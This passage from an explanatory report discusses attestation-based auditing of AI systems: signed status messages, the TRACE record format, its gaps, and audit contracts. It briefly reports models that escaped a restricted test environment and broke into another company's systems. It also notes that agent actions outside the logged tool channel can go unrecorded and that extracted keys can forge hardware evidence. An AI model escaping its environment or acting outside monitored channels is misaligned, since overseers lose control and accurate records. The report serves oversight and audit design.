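The draft describes a mismatch with the log as irrefutable proof that the publisher lied, but a publisher that sent the same false pass to both the recipient and the log would leave no mismatch. The publisher also signs each status message with its own key, so a recipient who checks only that signature might accept a false pass. Recipients should therefore also check the evidence signed inside the TEE. Having the software that judges the evidence write directly to the log would be safer too.

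Someone also has to make the comparison. A thousand servers reporting every minute for 92 days would produce about 132 million results. The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestations have no effect on security if the verifier only records them where nobody looks.

The signature on a status message covers the server's identity, the result, a counter and the time. An auditor in October could use it to confirm that a server passed at noon on 3 July, but not to find out which checks the server passed. The operator should therefore also keep the raw logs, which normally stay inside the protected environment, so that the auditor can repeat the checks.

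The counter resets to its starting value when a machine restarts, and recipients must then require a complete new attestation. An auditor can count these resets to detect restarts on a confidential virtual machine that has no TPM reset count.

### TRACE

An auditor who examines several companies may have to read a different kind of record at each one. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to be a common format for AI agents and other protected workloads. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the specification.

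*TRACE v0.1*, the specification's package page from June 2026, describes it as a developer preview that might change incompatibly before version 1.0. Each record is a single signed file that combines existing standards. The page gives a sample for an agent that processes payments:

| Part of the record | Contents of the sample | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identity | Evidence of how the agent got that identity |
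| Model | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | Confirmation from Anthropic, which does not publish the weights |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | A reference value |
| Policy | A hash, a version number and the mode "enforce" | The policy itself |
| Data class | "Confidential" | The reason for that label |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | The full transcript |
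| Build provenance | The build service, its security level and a hash | Trust in that service |
| Appraisal | The result "affirming" and the verifier's address | The verifier's approved list, and its independence |
| Transparency | The address of an entry in a public registry | A comparison with that entry |

The record also contains the time of issue and a public key. In the sample, the time of issue works out to 23 June 2025, but the registry address contains the date 23 June 2026. The sample is only an illustration with shortened hashes, but an auditor should look for this sort of mismatch in a real record.

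The output filter could be part of the policy. The policy hash would then cover the filter's rules and its 0.80 threshold, so changing the threshold to 0.99 would change the hash. The auditor would also have to check the enforcement mode, because a policy could have the same hash whether or not the software enforces it.

*TRACE v0.1* says anyone can verify each field independently without contacting the issuer, which is plausible for the signatures but not for everything they cover. An auditor who has only the record can't tell which tools the agent called or whether "confidential" was the right label. The identity field is also limited. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that this kind of identity can show that a trusted process is at the other end of a connection, but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

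The records described in OPAQUE (2026) are evidence that attested software, with a particular policy loaded, recorded a particular set of tool calls. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes much further when he says of future AI models and agents that people can "prove what they actually did". The reference software enforces policy where an agent calls tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other programs, so the transcript may not include actions the agent takes by another route.

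This weakens the example OPAQUE uses to promote the format, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE says the models found an unexpected way out of their restricted environment. A record of approved tool calls might have omitted the actions investigators needed to see, unless other software was monitoring the network.

TRACE records also inherit the weaknesses of the hardware. Someone who extracted a signing key, as researchers did in TEE.fail, could forge the hardware evidence behind a record for an agent that never ran in a TEE. The sample has no field for the user's request, the model's answer or its reasoning, so, unlike Proof-of-Guardrail, it can't show that the filter checked a particular answer.

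The June version supported Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's H100 and OPAQUE's own platform. The list did not include ordinary TPMs, so the server in the running example could not have produced a record from its TPM and IMA alone.

It is too early to judge adoption. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, but automated systems can download a package many times, and the figure doesn't show how many companies use it. In August, it was unclear who was responsible for the technical work. OPAQUE named the Coalition for Secure AI as the work's host in its announcement, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

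### What auditors can get, and who is asking for it

Some commercial services already offer part of this evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an Intel TDX virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy, which outsiders can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and the system prompt. An auditor would still have to ask whether the policy covers the output filter and its threshold.

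Ansari counts fifteen mechanisms with a commercial basis, but this doesn't mean that all fifteen are ready for an audit. The top rating requires only that a major provider uses the underlying technology in production, not that a complete system of oversight exists. Ansari assesses resistance to cheating separately. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. The agreement is reasonable for a small sample, but if anything the two differences suggest that the original ratings are slightly generous.

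Ansari compares the thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked American executive order and emerging British guidance, and finds that all depend on the computing power used to train a model. None creates a duty that applies when the model answers users, which is when an output filter runs.

Newer measures deal with audits more directly. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes an external auditor, according to the Associated Press.

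Unless the rules requiring an audit also give the auditor access to hardware evidence, the auditor has to secure that access in the contract before the audit period begins, because quotes can't be obtained retroactively. The contract should let the auditor choose the nonces, obtain records directly from the host and receive the raw logs. If the operator agrees only to screenshots and interviews, the auditor can still do the work, but the finding should state that there is no independent evidence of what the servers loaded.
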